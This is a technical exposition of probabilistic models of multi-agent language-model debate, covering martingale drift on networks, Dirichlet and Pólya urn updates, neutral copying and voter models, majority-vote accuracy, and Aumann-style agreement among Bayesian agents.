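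*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* restricts the martingale result to fully connected debates between identical agents, in which agents disagree only by chance.

Choi and colleagues also show how the condition can fail. Suppose three agents stand in a line, so that the middle agent sees all three answers and each end agent sees only its own and the middle one's. They all start with a weight of 1 on the correct answer and a total weight of 2. In the first round, only the agent at the left end answers correctly. The beliefs, from left to right, become

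2/4 = 0.5, 2/5 = 0.4 and 1/4 = 0.25

The middle agent's belief is 0.4, but the average of the three agents' beliefs is 0.383. By the drift formula, the middle agent's belief is expected to fall by about 0.006 in the next round. The expected changes for the left and right agents are −0.017 and +0.025.

Their second counterexample is a ring of four agents, each seeing itself and its two neighbours. With the same starting weights and one correct answer in the first round, three agents end up at 0.4. The fourth, opposite the one that was right, did not see the correct answer and falls to 0.2. The three agents it sees, itself included, average 0.333, so its drift is +0.05. Choi and colleagues tested a sparse form of debate with this layout, and they conjecture that short debates on it stay close to a martingale.

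They leave open which other networks satisfy the condition. If it must hold for every agent in every round, the only ones are made up of separate groups whose members all hold the same belief. In a group of agents connected directly or through each other, an agent with the highest belief can match its neighbours' average only if all its neighbours hold that same belief. The same is true of their neighbours, and so on through the group, so all its members must have equal beliefs.

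All the connected agents must see the same answers, so each must see every other's answer. Suppose one agent saw an answer that another did not. If that answer changed from wrong to right, only the first agent's belief would rise, so their beliefs could not be equal both before and after the change. The agents' total weights must also match, because the same answers change an agent's belief more when its total weight is smaller. The agents can still differ in how they divide their remaining weight among the wrong answers.

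Equal starting beliefs are therefore not enough to prevent drift in later rounds. For example, if one agent has weights of 3 and 2 and a connected agent has weights of 30 and 20, both start with a belief of 0.6, and neither has any drift in the first round. If both answer correctly, their beliefs become 0.714 and 0.615, and from then on each belief drifts towards the other.

### Two agents with different beliefs

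Suppose two connected agents each have a total weight of 5. The first has weights 4 and 1, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.8. The second has weights 2 and 3, so its belief is 0.4. Each agent sees both answers.

| Answers in this round | Probability | Next belief of the 0.8 agent | Next belief of the 0.4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.32 | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| One correct | 0.56 | 0.714 | 0.429 |
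| Neither correct | 0.12 | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| Expected value | | 0.743 | 0.457 |

The expected number of correct answers is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which gives the last row directly as (4 + 1.2)/7 and (2 + 1.2)/7. Each agent's expected accuracy moves 0.057 towards the other's, and their average stays at 0.6. A researcher who tracked only the weaker agent would see its expected accuracy rise from 40% to 45.7% and might credit the debate with the improvement, although the stronger agent's expected accuracy falls by the same amount.

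The agents themselves expect no change in their beliefs. In the Dirichlet model, an agent updates as if every answer it sees came from the same unknown proportions, whoever gave it. The 0.8 agent therefore gives its peer's answer a 0.8 chance of being correct, just like its own. It expects 1.6 correct answers and a next belief of (4 + 1.6)/7 = 0.8. The 0.4 agent expects 0.8 correct answers and a next belief of (2 + 0.8)/7 = 0.4. An observer who knows both sets of weights expects 1.2 correct answers and sees that both agents expect the wrong number.

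### The group's belief

Choi and colleagues found that a group's collective belief can be a martingale even when its members' beliefs are not. In the example, 6 of the group's total weight of 10 is on the correct answer, so the collective belief is 0.6. The observer expects each of the two agents to add 1.2 to its weight on the correct answer, while the group's total weight rises to 14. The expected next collective belief is therefore (6 + 2.4)/14, which is still 0.6.

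An agent's belief counts towards the collective belief in proportion to the agent's total weight, but the agent's influence on the next round is proportional to the number of agents that see its answer. The collective belief has zero drift exactly when the average belief is the same under both weightings.

Choi and colleagues show that it is sufficient for all agents to have the same total weight and the same number of neighbours. They describe this as all agents being connected to each other, but the ring also satisfies it. In the ring example, the agents' drifts are +0.05, −0.025, −0.025 and 0, so the average does not change. It is also enough for each agent's total weight to be proportional to the number of answers it sees. Three agents in a line see 2, 3 and 2 answers, so their collective belief would be a martingale if their starting totals were 4, 6 and 4, because the totals stay in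 proportion as they grow.

When some agents are firmer than others, the collective belief and the plain average can move in opposite directions, so whether the debate improves the group depends on which of the two is used. Suppose the 0.8 agent has weights 40 and 10 instead of 4 and 1, and the 0.4 agent still has 2 and 3. Their expected next beliefs are 0.792 and 0.457. The plain average rises from 0.6 to 0.625 because the agent with the lower belief is easier to move. The collective belief falls from 0.764 to 0.753 because the firm agent holds most of the existing weight but gives only one of the two new answers. If the 0.4 agent is the firm one, with weights 20 and 30, the plain average falls to 0.575 and the collective belief rises from 0.436 to 0.447.

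An earlier urn model, presented in *A Polya Contagion Model for Networks* (Hayhoe, Alajaji and Gharesifard, 2017), avoids this discrepancy. Each node in a network has its own urn but draws from a pool of its own and its neighbours' balls. The drawn colour determines which balls are added to the node's own urn. An urn with more balls contributes more to the pool, so firmness affects the draws as well as the total. If every node is connected to every other and every draw adds the same number of balls, all the pools are identical and the pooled share is a martingale even when the urns differ in size. A single urn has zero drift only when its share equals that of its pool.

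*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu et al.) states the martingale property for the plain average of the agents' beliefs, not for each agent's belief. In its version of debate, each agent replaces its belief with a fixed mixture of its own belief and its peers', and all agents have equal influence. If the mixture is six-sevenths own belief and one-seventh peer's belief, agents at 0.8 and 0.4 move to 0.743 and 0.457, the expected values in the table above. Because this rule involves no random answers, the average stays exactly constant, whereas in the Dirichlet model it is constant only in expectation and can end up far from where it started.

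### Constant averages without the martingale property

If all agents start with the same belief, each agent's expected accuracy stays constant on any fixed network, even where beliefs are not martingales. The proof is by induction. Averaging the general formula over all the ways the debate could have gone so far gives

E[p′] = (S × E[p] + n × average of the neighbours' E[p]) / (S + n)

This step works because S and n are not random. If every agent's mean belief in one round is m, the right-hand side is (S × m + n × m)/(S + n) = m, so every agent's mean belief in the next round is also m. All the agents start at m, so their mean beliefs stay at m in every round. This holds even if the network has one-way links and the agents have different total weights.

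The line of three agents shows how this is compatible with drift. When only the left agent answers correctly, the right agent's drift is +0.025. When only the left agent answers wrongly, the beliefs become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, and the right agent's drift is −0.025. Each case has probability 1/8, so the two drifts cancel on average, and the drifts for the other combinations of answers cancel in the same way.

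The model therefore predicts that the average accuracy of identical agents on a ring stays exactly constant in debates of any length. Choi and colleagues' conjecture that the ring is close to a martingale is a separate claim about drift from particular points in the debate. Testing it would require stopping debates partway, rerunning the next round many times from the same point, and comparing the average resulting belief with the belief at that point.

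*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* proposes a design in which only the leader receives messages from its peers. It proves that the neighbour-average condition then generally fails for the leader, so the martingale theorem does not apply. But if the leader and its peers start with the same belief and the leader receives their messages on a fixed schedule, the same induction shows that its mean belief still doesn't change.

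The proposed leader consults peers only when it is unsure, so the answers affect whether it counts a peer's answer, and the induction no longer applies. Suppose a leader with weights 3 and 2 counts its own first answer. If its belief rises to 0.667, it stops. If its belief falls to 0.5, it counts one more answer of its own and one from a peer whose belief is 0.6. Averaged over both outcomes, its belief rises from 0.6 to 0.605. If the leader instead starts with weights 2 and 3 and the peer's belief is 0.4, the same rule lowers its mean belief from 0.4 to 0.395. In these examples, consulting peers only when unsure slightly reinforces whichever answer was already ahead.

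### In what sense the update is Bayesian

Choi and colleagues call the update Bayesian because of a standard result. If an agent has a Dirichlet prior over some unknown proportions and sees independent draws from them, its posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with the counts of those draws added to the prior's weights. Their proof therefore assumes that the neighbours' answers are draws from the proportions the agent is trying to learn. In the debate, however, each neighbour draws its own proportions from its own weights, so the update does not match the process that produces the answers.

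For identical agents, the error does not affect the average. Take five fully connected agents with weights 3 and 2. Each agent correctly expects three correct answers out of five, but it misjudges how those answers go together:

| Correct answers out of five | Next belief | Probability according to the agent | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 11.9% | 7.7% |
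| 2 | 0.5 | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 23.8% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 16.7% | 7.8% |

The agent thinks one unknown set of proportions governs all five answers, so it expects them to agree more often than they do. It gives consensus a probability of 21.4%, but the true probability is 8.8%. The martingale property still holds because the agent's next belief depends on the answers only through the number of correct ones, and the agent predicts the mean of that number correctly. The neighbour-average condition thus ensures that the agent's predictive distribution has the same mean as the true distribution, but not that the two distributions are the same.

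They would be the same if identical agents took turns and everyone counted each answer before the next agent spoke. The first answer would be correct with probability 3/5. If it was, all the agents would have weights of 4 and 2, and the next answer would be correct with probability 4/6, as the agent's model predicts. Fong and colleagues' predictive resampling also makes one draw at a time and updates after each. The mismatch in the table arises because all five agents answer before any updates.

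Even with turn-taking, the agents would be learning how often each answer comes up, not which answer is true, because that is what the proportions in the Dirichlet model describe. Suppose an agent with weights 3 and 2 hears from 100 peers, and 60 of them give the first answer. Its belief in that answer starts at 3/5, or 0.6, and becomes 63/105, which is also 0.6. If it instead regarded the peers as independent witnesses, each 70% accurate, the lead of 20 votes would make it almost certain that the first answer is right.

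In the debate model, though, the agents draw their answers from their weights, with the same probabilities whichever answer is correct. For someone who knows everyone's weights, the likelihoods are therefore equal, and Bayes' rule leaves the probability that each answer is correct unchanged. The answers give that person no evidence about the truth, which is why belief in the truth doesn't rise as it does for an agent with a correct model of informative evidence.

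The agents nonetheless treat each answer as a new observation. An isolated agent that starts with weights 3 and 2 has a total weight of 25 after 20 rounds. Its belief is then as firm as if it had made 20 more observations, although it has only counted its own guesses. In a group, agents also count answers that already reflect their own earlier answers.

An agent that doesn't know a peer's starting weights could learn from the peer's first answer if those weights reflect information the agent lacks. A Bayesian agent would allow for the overlap between later answers and earlier ones, and would learn nothing new from its own answers. The Dirichlet update instead counts every answer equally in every round.

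### Models in which answers are evidence

Other models of debate let answers depend on the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a model by Hu and colleagues in which a hidden concept governs what agents say. Each agent updates its beliefs according to how probable its peers' responses would be under each possible concept. Hu and colleagues also assume that at least one initial response, called a correct seed, fits the true concept better than it fits any other. This assumption gives the group information about the truth that the Dirichlet model lacks.

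One of their theorems is that expected correctness in the next round is higher when the current responses include one that strongly fits the true concept. This compares two possible sets of current responses rather than two successive rounds, so it is compatible with zero drift. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one also raises the next belief in the Dirichlet model, by 0.1 in the five-agent example. The disagreement with Choi and colleagues comes from another theorem, that debate beats the initial majority vote. That theorem requires the seed and additional regularity conditions.

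*Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) likewise treats peers' responses as noisy evidence about possible solutions, including the theorems and intermediate steps that lead to them. This is closer to the treasure-chest example, where an agent could check its peer's working. But the paper also observes that an agent can move towards a wrong answer even when its peers' solutions contain useful information. Once answers can carry evidence, an agent can drift towards the right answer or a wrong one, depending on how informative the answers are and how well it interprets them.

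## Where beliefs settle, and when agents reach consensus

A belief with zero drift can still move far from where it started, but its total movement is limited, so in a long enough debate it has to settle. The value it settles at varies from run to run, and agents whose beliefs settle at the same value may still give different answers. The examples below use questions with two possible answers.

### Why a belief has to settle

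The martingale convergence theorem applies to any martingale that stays between fixed bounds. If a belief Mₙ is a martingale between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 it approaches a limit M∞, and

E[M∞] = M₀

The limit is random, but its mean is the starting belief.

Suppose a trader can buy and sell a share whose price is the belief, buying when the price is below 0.4 and selling when it rises above 0.6. Every completed trade earns at least 0.2, and a share still held when trading stops loses at most 0.4. Since the price is a martingale, the expected profit is zero, so the expected number of completed trades is at most 0.4/0.2 = 2, however long trading goes on. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, so the belief can't swing back and forth between two levels forever.

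A second argument bounds how much a belief can move. The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the limit. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean M₀ has a variance of at most M₀(1 − M₀). For a belief that starts at 0.6, the step variances therefore add up to at most 0.24, and they reach that total only if every run ends at 0 or 1.

The unused part of the budget is the expected value of M∞(1 − M∞). It also measures disagreement, because two agents that share a belief p and answer independently give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). The agents therefore always agree in the end if the budget is all used up, and disagree as often as they did at the start if none of it is used.

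The theorem holds only under probabilities that make the belief a martingale. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, an agent watching a coin with a misspecified model is certain that its belief will settle, but under the coin's true probabilities the belief never settles.

### Pólya's urn and the weight of early answers

Suppose a Pólya urn holds three white balls for the correct answer and two black balls for the wrong one. This is the Dirichlet model with identical agents that take turns.

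The share of white balls is a martingale, so it converges. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that the limit has a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of white and black balls. With three white balls and two black, the limit has mean 0.6 and variance 0.04. About 31% of runs settle below 0.5, with the wrong answer in the majority.

A process can settle down and still have a random limit, which economists call lock-in. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of how this can happen. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) illustrates it by plotting several runs of 1,000 draws from an urn that starts with one ball of each colour. In each run the share of black balls soon becomes almost fixed, but the value differs between runs. For this urn, every possible number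 of black balls is equally likely after any number of draws, so the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The steps shrink because each new ball makes up a smaller fraction of the urn. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) gives the variance of a step as p(1 − p)/T², where p is the share before the draw and T is the total after the draw adds one ball. In the example, the first answer moves the belief to either 0.667 or 0.5, a gap of 0.167. By the 101st answer, the gap between the two possible beliefs is only 0.009. Since the expected limit always equals the current belief, the expected limits differ by the same amounts. The first ten answers account for two-thirds of the variance of the limit.

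Early answers have this influence only because later agents react to them, since every answer adds one ball to the final count. Pemantle proves that the sequence of colours is exchangeable, so a correct answer followed by a wrong one is as likely as the reverse (each has probability 0.2 here). Someone who learned only the 101st answer would therefore learn as much about the limit as someone who learned only the first. An observer who has followed the debate learns less from the 101st answer because they already know the first hundred.

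A small change to the rule can replace the random limit with a fixed one. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the colour not drawn. Pemantle's example adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, and the share then converges to 0.5 in every run. Convergence is so slow that, by the growth rate Pemantle reports, halving the distance from 0.5 takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many draws. A limit theorem may therefore be a poor guide to a debate of five rounds, so the calculations below also give figures for short debates.

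### Five agents that answer at once

If five identical, fully connected agents start with weights 3 and 2 and answer simultaneously, each agent's total weight grows by 5 per round. In round t, each belief therefore moves a fraction r = 1/(t + 1) of the way towards that round's share of correct answers. The fraction is a half in the first round and a third in the second.

If the shared belief is p, the share of correct answers among five independent agents has variance p(1 − p)/5. The belief moves by r times the difference between this share and p, so its next value has variance r² × p(1 − p)/5. The expected value of p(1 − p) falls by the same amount:

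E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p) × (1 − r²/5)

In the first round, 0.24 becomes 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.228. In the limit, it is

0.24 × (1 − 1/(5 × 2²)) × (1 − 1/(5 × 3²)) × (1 − 1/(5 × 4²)) × … ≈ 0.211

The limiting belief therefore has a variance of about 0.24 − 0.211 = 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The first round contributes 0.012 of this variance, or about 41%, and the first five rounds contribute 78%.

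Debate brings the agents only slightly closer to consensus, even though their beliefs are identical throughout. The chance that two given agents disagree, which is twice the expected value of p(1 − p), falls from 48% to 45.6% after one round and to about 42% in the limit. The chance that all five agree rises from 8.8% to 12.3% after one round and to about 18% in the limit.

The variance of 0.029 is lower than the 0.04 of the ordinary Pólya urn, although both start with the same weights and add one unit per answer. When agents take turns, each correct answer makes the next more likely to be correct, so a lead that arises by chance reinforces itself immediately. When five agents answer at the same time, their answers can't influence each other, and their errors partly cancel. After the first five answers, the variance of the belief is 0.02 if the agents take turns and 0.012 if they answer together.

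Correlated answers have the opposite effect. If all five agents give the same answer as each other in each round, each round adds five balls of one colour, and the limit has a variance of 0.12. The mean is 0.6 in all three cases, so these differences would not affect average accuracy.

The full distribution of the limit is harder to find than its variance. *Two-color balanced affine urn models with multiple drawings II* (2015) notes that urns with several draws per step are generally harder to analyse than urns with one. Chen and Kuba (2011), in *On generalized Pólya urn models*, studied a version in which the balls in each step are drawn without replacement, and found that its limit does not have a Beta distribution. The debate model differs slightly from this version because agents draw independently.

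### Memory and the size of each step

The agents always agree if their shared belief reaches 0 or 1. Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti (2022), in *Networks of reinforced stochastic processes*, show when this can happen for any martingale between 0 and 1 that moves a fraction rₙ of the way towards new information at step n. It depends on how fast rₙ shrinks.

If rₙ is close to 1/n, as in the Dirichlet model, a belief that starts strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of converging to 0 or 1, because past answers always carry enough weight to prevent it. If rₙ shrinks more slowly than 1/n but faster than 1/√n, some runs end at 0 or 1 and others don't. If rₙ shrinks like 1/√n or more slowly, so that its squares add up to infinity, every run ends at 0 or 1, provided the new information stays random while the belief is between them. The probability of ending at 1 then equals the starting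 belief.

If the five agents instead move halfway towards the latest answers in every round, the expected value of p(1 − p) still falls to 0.228 in the first round. But it then keeps falling by 5% per round, reaching a tenth of its starting value after 45 rounds. All the agents end up certain of the same answer, which is correct with probability 0.6. Their beliefs have no drift under either rule, so a researcher who tracked only average accuracy could not tell the rules apart.

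The halfway rule may be closer to how language models debate. The prompts that Choi and colleagues used contain the question, the other agents' latest responses and the agent's own latest response, but no earlier rounds, so the agent cannot tell from the prompt how many answers it has already counted. Its own latest response may still reflect some of what it read before, so the prompt alone is not enough to determine which rule fits better.

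Agents with different starting beliefs can also settle at a shared value. Aletti and colleagues consider a network in which each agent chooses between two actions, with probabilities that depend on its own and its neighbours' inclinations. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the update steps do not shrink too fast, all the inclinations converge to the same random limit. A weighted average of the inclinations is a martingale, so the mean of the limit equals the mean of this average at the start.

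### Consensus by neutral copying

In neutral copying, each agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen group member, whether or not it is correct. The agents have no weights and no memory beyond their current answers. The two standard versions differ in timing. In the voter model, as *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) describes it, one random agent at a time adopts the answer of a random neighbour. In the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, all agents copy at once. If two of five agents are correct, each agent has a 2/5 chance of being correct in the next round, so the expected number of correct agents is still two.

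The share of correct agents is therefore a martingale. Unlike the belief in the Dirichlet model, it can settle only at 0 or 1, because it keeps moving as agents that disagree copy each other. Once all the agents give the same answer, they have nothing else to copy, so the process can't leave that state, which is called an absorbing state.

*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for the Voter Model on Complete Bipartite Graphs* (2020) explains why the voter model on any finite connected network reaches consensus with probability 1. From every state, there is some chance of reaching consensus within a fixed number of steps, and the process gets this chance again and again. With five agents that copy simultaneously, the most even split is three against two. The chance that all five happen to copy the same answer in the next round is then

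(3/5)⁵ + (2/5)⁵ = 0.088

Other splits give a higher chance. The probability that the agents still disagree after 50 rounds is therefore at most 0.912⁵⁰, or about 1%. The one exception under simultaneous copying is a pair of agents that always copy each other, because they would swap answers forever.

The martingale property also gives the probability that the consensus is correct. At consensus, the share of correct agents is either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of a correct consensus. The expected value never changes, so this probability equals the initial share of correct agents. *Consensus time in a voter model with concealed and publicly expressed opinions* (2018) uses this argument for people who may express an opinion they don't hold. In that model, the martingale is a weighted average of expressed and concealed opinions, so the expressed opinions alone would give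 the wrong probability.

We can reach the same result by tracing the final answer backwards. Each agent copied it from someone, who had copied it from someone else, and the chain leads back to one agent's first answer. The other four first answers have no effect on the consensus. If all agents have equal influence, each first answer is equally likely to be the source, so when every agent starts with a 60% chance of being right, the consensus is also right 60% of the time.

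In a network where some agents have more influence, an answer wins with probability equal to the summed influence of the agents that start with it, rather than their share of the group. *Agent-based models for the evolution of morphological alternation patterns* (2026) proves this in a model of how word forms spread among speakers. *Voter Model Meets Rumour Spreading* (2025) gives a general method for calculating these influences from the probabilities with which agents copy each other. In the line of three agents from the previous section, where each agent copies one of the answers it sees, including its own, the influences are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The consensus is therefore correct 43% of the time if only the middle agent starts with the correct answer, and 29% of the time if only an end agent does.

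Consensus is no longer certain if agents refuse to copy answers too far from their own. *Fluctuation versus fixation in the one-dimensional constrained voter model* (2013) analyses such a model, in which opposite extremes can both persist. It uses the convergence theorem and the same stopping argument to prove a lower bound on the probability of consensus.

Geneticists call the random movement of such shares "genetic drift", but here "drift" means a change in the expected share, and neutral copying has none. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the genetic model to text that language models produce and then learn from. If a word has no advantage and fills k of the M positions in a body of text, it eventually fills all of them with probability k/M and otherwise disappears.

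### Neutral copying among language models

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way in a naming game, where agents repeatedly propose labels for the same object. No label is correct and no agent earns a reward. In one experiment, 24 GPT-4o agents chose from three labels. They moved towards agreement, but different labels won in different runs.

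Tanaka explains this with a model intermediate between neutral copying and the Dirichlet model. Each agent assigns a probability to every label. A randomly chosen speaker draws a label from its probabilities, and a randomly chosen listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. The group's average probability for each label is a martingale. If α = 1, the listener copies the label, consensus is certain, and each label wins with probability equal to its initial average. For smaller α, Tanaka does not prove consensus, but in simulations one label tends to win in each run.

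Sampling starts this process. If speakers sent all their probabilities instead of a single label, agents that all began undecided would stay undecided. With single labels, one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next. Messages that contain several sampled labels are less noisy and slow the process.

The model predicts that the number of interactions needed for consensus grows with the square of the group's size. Tanaka found roughly this pattern with both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The early speed of the process also fell with group size about as fast as predicted.

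Group size also affects how much a slight bias matters. In a game with the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run among eight GPT-4o agents, while "Cat" consistently won among 800. In Tanaka's approximation, a speaker bias that raises the odds of one label by a factor of e^h makes that label win with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

when each message contains one label and there are N agents. For example, if h = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the favoured label wins 54% of the time among eight agents and almost always among 800. A larger group averages out more of the sampling noise, so a weak bias can decide the outcome. If agents have a slight bias towards a wrong answer, a larger group will adopt that answer more reliably.

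Tanaka concludes that agreement among language models is not, on its own, evidence of collective reasoning. The naming game supports this well, since its agents agreed when there was nothing to reason about. But the game can't show how much of the agreement in a debate about arithmetic comes from copying, because agents in that debate can check their peers' working.

### Why the vote can change when the average belief does not

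The probability that a vote is right is not proportional to the voters' belief. For five independent agents with belief p, it is

10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

At a belief of 0.6, this gives 68.3%. Raising the belief to 0.7 adds 15.4 percentage points, but lowering it to 0.5 subtracts 18.3. If debate moves the belief up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the average belief stays at 0.6 but the vote becomes less accurate on average.

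The table shows five agents that start with a belief of 0.6 and answer independently in the first round. The upper rows use the Dirichlet model with weights 3 and 2, and the lower rows use simultaneous neutral copying. Each agent's individual accuracy is 60% throughout.

| | Before debate | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet model: two given agents disagree | 48.0% | 45.6% | 43.4% | 42.1% |
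| Dirichlet model: all five agree | 8.8% | 12.3% | 15.7% | about 18% |
| Dirichlet model: the vote is right | 68.3% | 66.7% | 65.6% | about 65% |
| Neutral copying: two given agents disagree | 48.0% | 38.4% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Neutral copying: all five agree | 8.8% | 24.9% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Neutral copying: the vote is right | 68.3% | 63.5% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

Under neutral copying, the vote loses all of its advantage over a single agent, most of it in the first two rounds. Larger groups lose more. With 101 agents, a vote before debate is right about 98% of the time, but a consensus reached by neutral copying is still right only 60% of the time. In the Dirichlet model, five agents keep more than half of the vote's advantage however long they debate.

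On hard questions, the effect reverses. If every agent starts with a belief of 0.4, a vote before debate is right 31.7% of the time. One round of the Dirichlet model with weights 2 and 3 raises this to 33.3%, and consensus by neutral copying raises it to 40%. Voting increases the advantage of the more likely answer, and random movement in beliefs undoes some of that increase, which helps when the more likely answer is wrong.

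Average accuracy over a test set can therefore rise or fall. Suppose agents have a belief of 0.9 in the correct answer on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Before debate, a majority vote of five agents is right 99.1% of the time on the first half and 16.3% on the second, an average of 57.7%. After the agents reach consensus by neutral copying, the vote is right 90% and 30% of the time, an average of 60%. A researcher would measure a 2.3-point improvement after debate, although the agents only copied each other at random.

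### How many voters a guarantee needs

Choi and colleagues' first theorem concerns votes without any debate. It assumes that N agents answer independently with the same beliefs, and that the correct answer is the most likely of K possible answers. If Δ is its lead over the second most likely answer and N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

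As N grows, the probability that the vote picks the correct answer approaches 1, even if each agent is usually wrong. For example, if each agent had a 32.5% chance of choosing the correct answer out of four and a 22.5% chance of choosing each of the others, a large enough vote would still almost always pick the correct one.

The lead in this example is 0.1, so the theorem applies only to groups of more than 4/0.1² = 400 agents. With 401 agents, the guaranteed accuracy is still practically zero, and guaranteeing 95% accuracy takes about 3,000 agents. The vote itself is much more accurate than the guarantee, since with the probabilities above, 401 agents would pick the correct answer about 99% of the time.

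For smaller groups, Choi and colleagues prove a separate bound that applies whenever each agent is right more than half the time:

1 − exp(−2N × (p − 1/2)²)

For five agents with a belief of 0.6, this bound guarantees an accuracy of only 9.5%, while the true accuracy is 68.3%. Neither bound is very informative for the five-agent debates in the paper's experiments. For groups this small, it is better to calculate the accuracy of the vote directly, as in the table.

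More voters also don't help on questions where a wrong answer is the most likely one. In the test set with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3, a vote among thousands of independent agents would be right on nearly all of the 0.9 half and wrong on nearly all of the 0.3 half. Its average accuracy would be about 50%, lower than the 60% of a single agent.

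## Why rational agents can agree and still be wrong

In the Dirichlet model and in neutral copying, agents react to each other's answers whether or not those answers contain any evidence. Suppose instead that each agent holds real evidence and uses Bayes' rule with a correct model of what its peers' statements reveal. If these agents keep exchanging beliefs, they end up agreeing. But the belief they agree on can leave out most of their combined evidence, and even a belief based on all of it can favour a wrong answer.

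### Common knowledge

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who share a prior and then receive different private information. He proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

For the proof, let C be everything that is common knowledge. The first person also has private information, which C narrows to several possibilities. If it is common knowledge that this person's posterior is 0.7, it must be 0.7 under each of them. By iterated expectations, an onlooker who knows only C must then also have a posterior of 0.7. The same argument shows that the second person's posterior equals the onlooker's, so the two people have the same posterior.

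Agents can know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, two agents estimate the probability that a number drawn at random from 1 to 4 is either 1 or 4. The first agent learns only whether the number is above 2, and the second learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, the first agent considers 1 and 2 possible, so its belief is 1/2. The second considers 1, 2 and 3 possible, so its belief is 1/3.

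Each can work out the other's belief, but the second agent doesn't know that the first has done so. If the number were 3, the first agent would consider 3 and 4 possible, and couldn't tell whether the second agent's belief was 1/3 or 1. The beliefs are therefore not common knowledge, and they can differ.

The theorem also requires a shared prior. Two agents that start at 0.5 and 0.9 and never see any evidence can know each other's beliefs exactly and still disagree. Copies of one language model might share a prior, but different models need not. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, which might count against the assumption of equal priors. He did not think this was conclusive, because people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

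### How exchanging beliefs leads to agreement

In the number example, the two agents announce their beliefs in turn. The first says 1/2, which reveals nothing, because the first agent would say 1/2 whatever the number was. The second says 1/3, so the first learns that the number is not 4. If the number were 3, the first agent would now know this and announce 0. Instead it says 1/2 again, so the second agent can rule out 3, and its belief rises to 1/2.

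*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if each agent's information can take only finitely many forms. An informative announcement rules out at least one possibility, so only finitely many announcements can be informative. Once no further announcement would be informative, the agents' beliefs are common knowledge and therefore, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

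They also showed that two agents can repeat the same conflicting beliefs for any chosen number of rounds before they suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they count a dialogue as finished only when neither agent will change its mind again. A debate that stops as soon as a round passes without changes could therefore stop too early, even if the agents reason perfectly.

Agents can need several exchanges to agree, partly because a belief does not reveal how much evidence supports it. Aumann imagines two people with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, which corresponds to weights of 1 and 1 in the Dirichlet model. One sees three heads in four tosses and the other sees one head in four, so their beliefs that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. But a belief of 2/3 could also come from a single toss that landed heads. If neither knows how many tosses the other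 saw, each may at first give more weight to their own tosses. Each then learns more from the other's revised belief, and they continue exchanging beliefs until the two are equal.

Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Asymptotic agreement in distributed estimation*, studied larger groups whose members make new observations and send their estimates to randomly chosen others. Each agent's record keeps growing, so under the shared prior its belief is a martingale between 0 and 1 and must converge by the martingale convergence theorem.

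Settling alone does not produce agreement, since the beliefs of agents that never communicate settle too. Suppose, however, that two agents' beliefs settle at X and Y, and that each agent's final record determines both values. Let Θ be 1 if the answer in question is correct and 0 if it is not. Since X is the expected value of Θ given a record that includes Y, iterated expectations give E[ΘY] = E[XY]. Since Y is the expected value of Θ given the other agent's record, E[ΘY] also equals E[Y²]. Therefore E[XY] = E[Y²], and by symmetry E[XY] = E[X²]. The expected squared gap is then

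E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] − 2E[XY] + E[Y²] = 0

so X and Y are equal with probability 1.

*Convergence and Asymptotic Agreement in Distributed Decision Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1984) extends these results to agents that exchange provisional decisions instead of beliefs. Such decisions need not form a martingale, so the paper uses a different proof. It assumes that every agent can reach every other, directly or through other agents, and that these lines of communication are used infinitely often. In some of the paper's models, agents remember only their own last decision and the latest message they received, much as in debates where the prompt contains only the most recent responses. These agents still come to agree under further conditions on timing and how errors are penalized.

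Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents can bring their beliefs within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know. It holds because a large disagreement forces a large change in belief, and the expected sum of squared changes in a bounded martingale is limited. For a gap of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, 1/(δε²) is 1,000, so the bound guarantees little about a debate of a few rounds.

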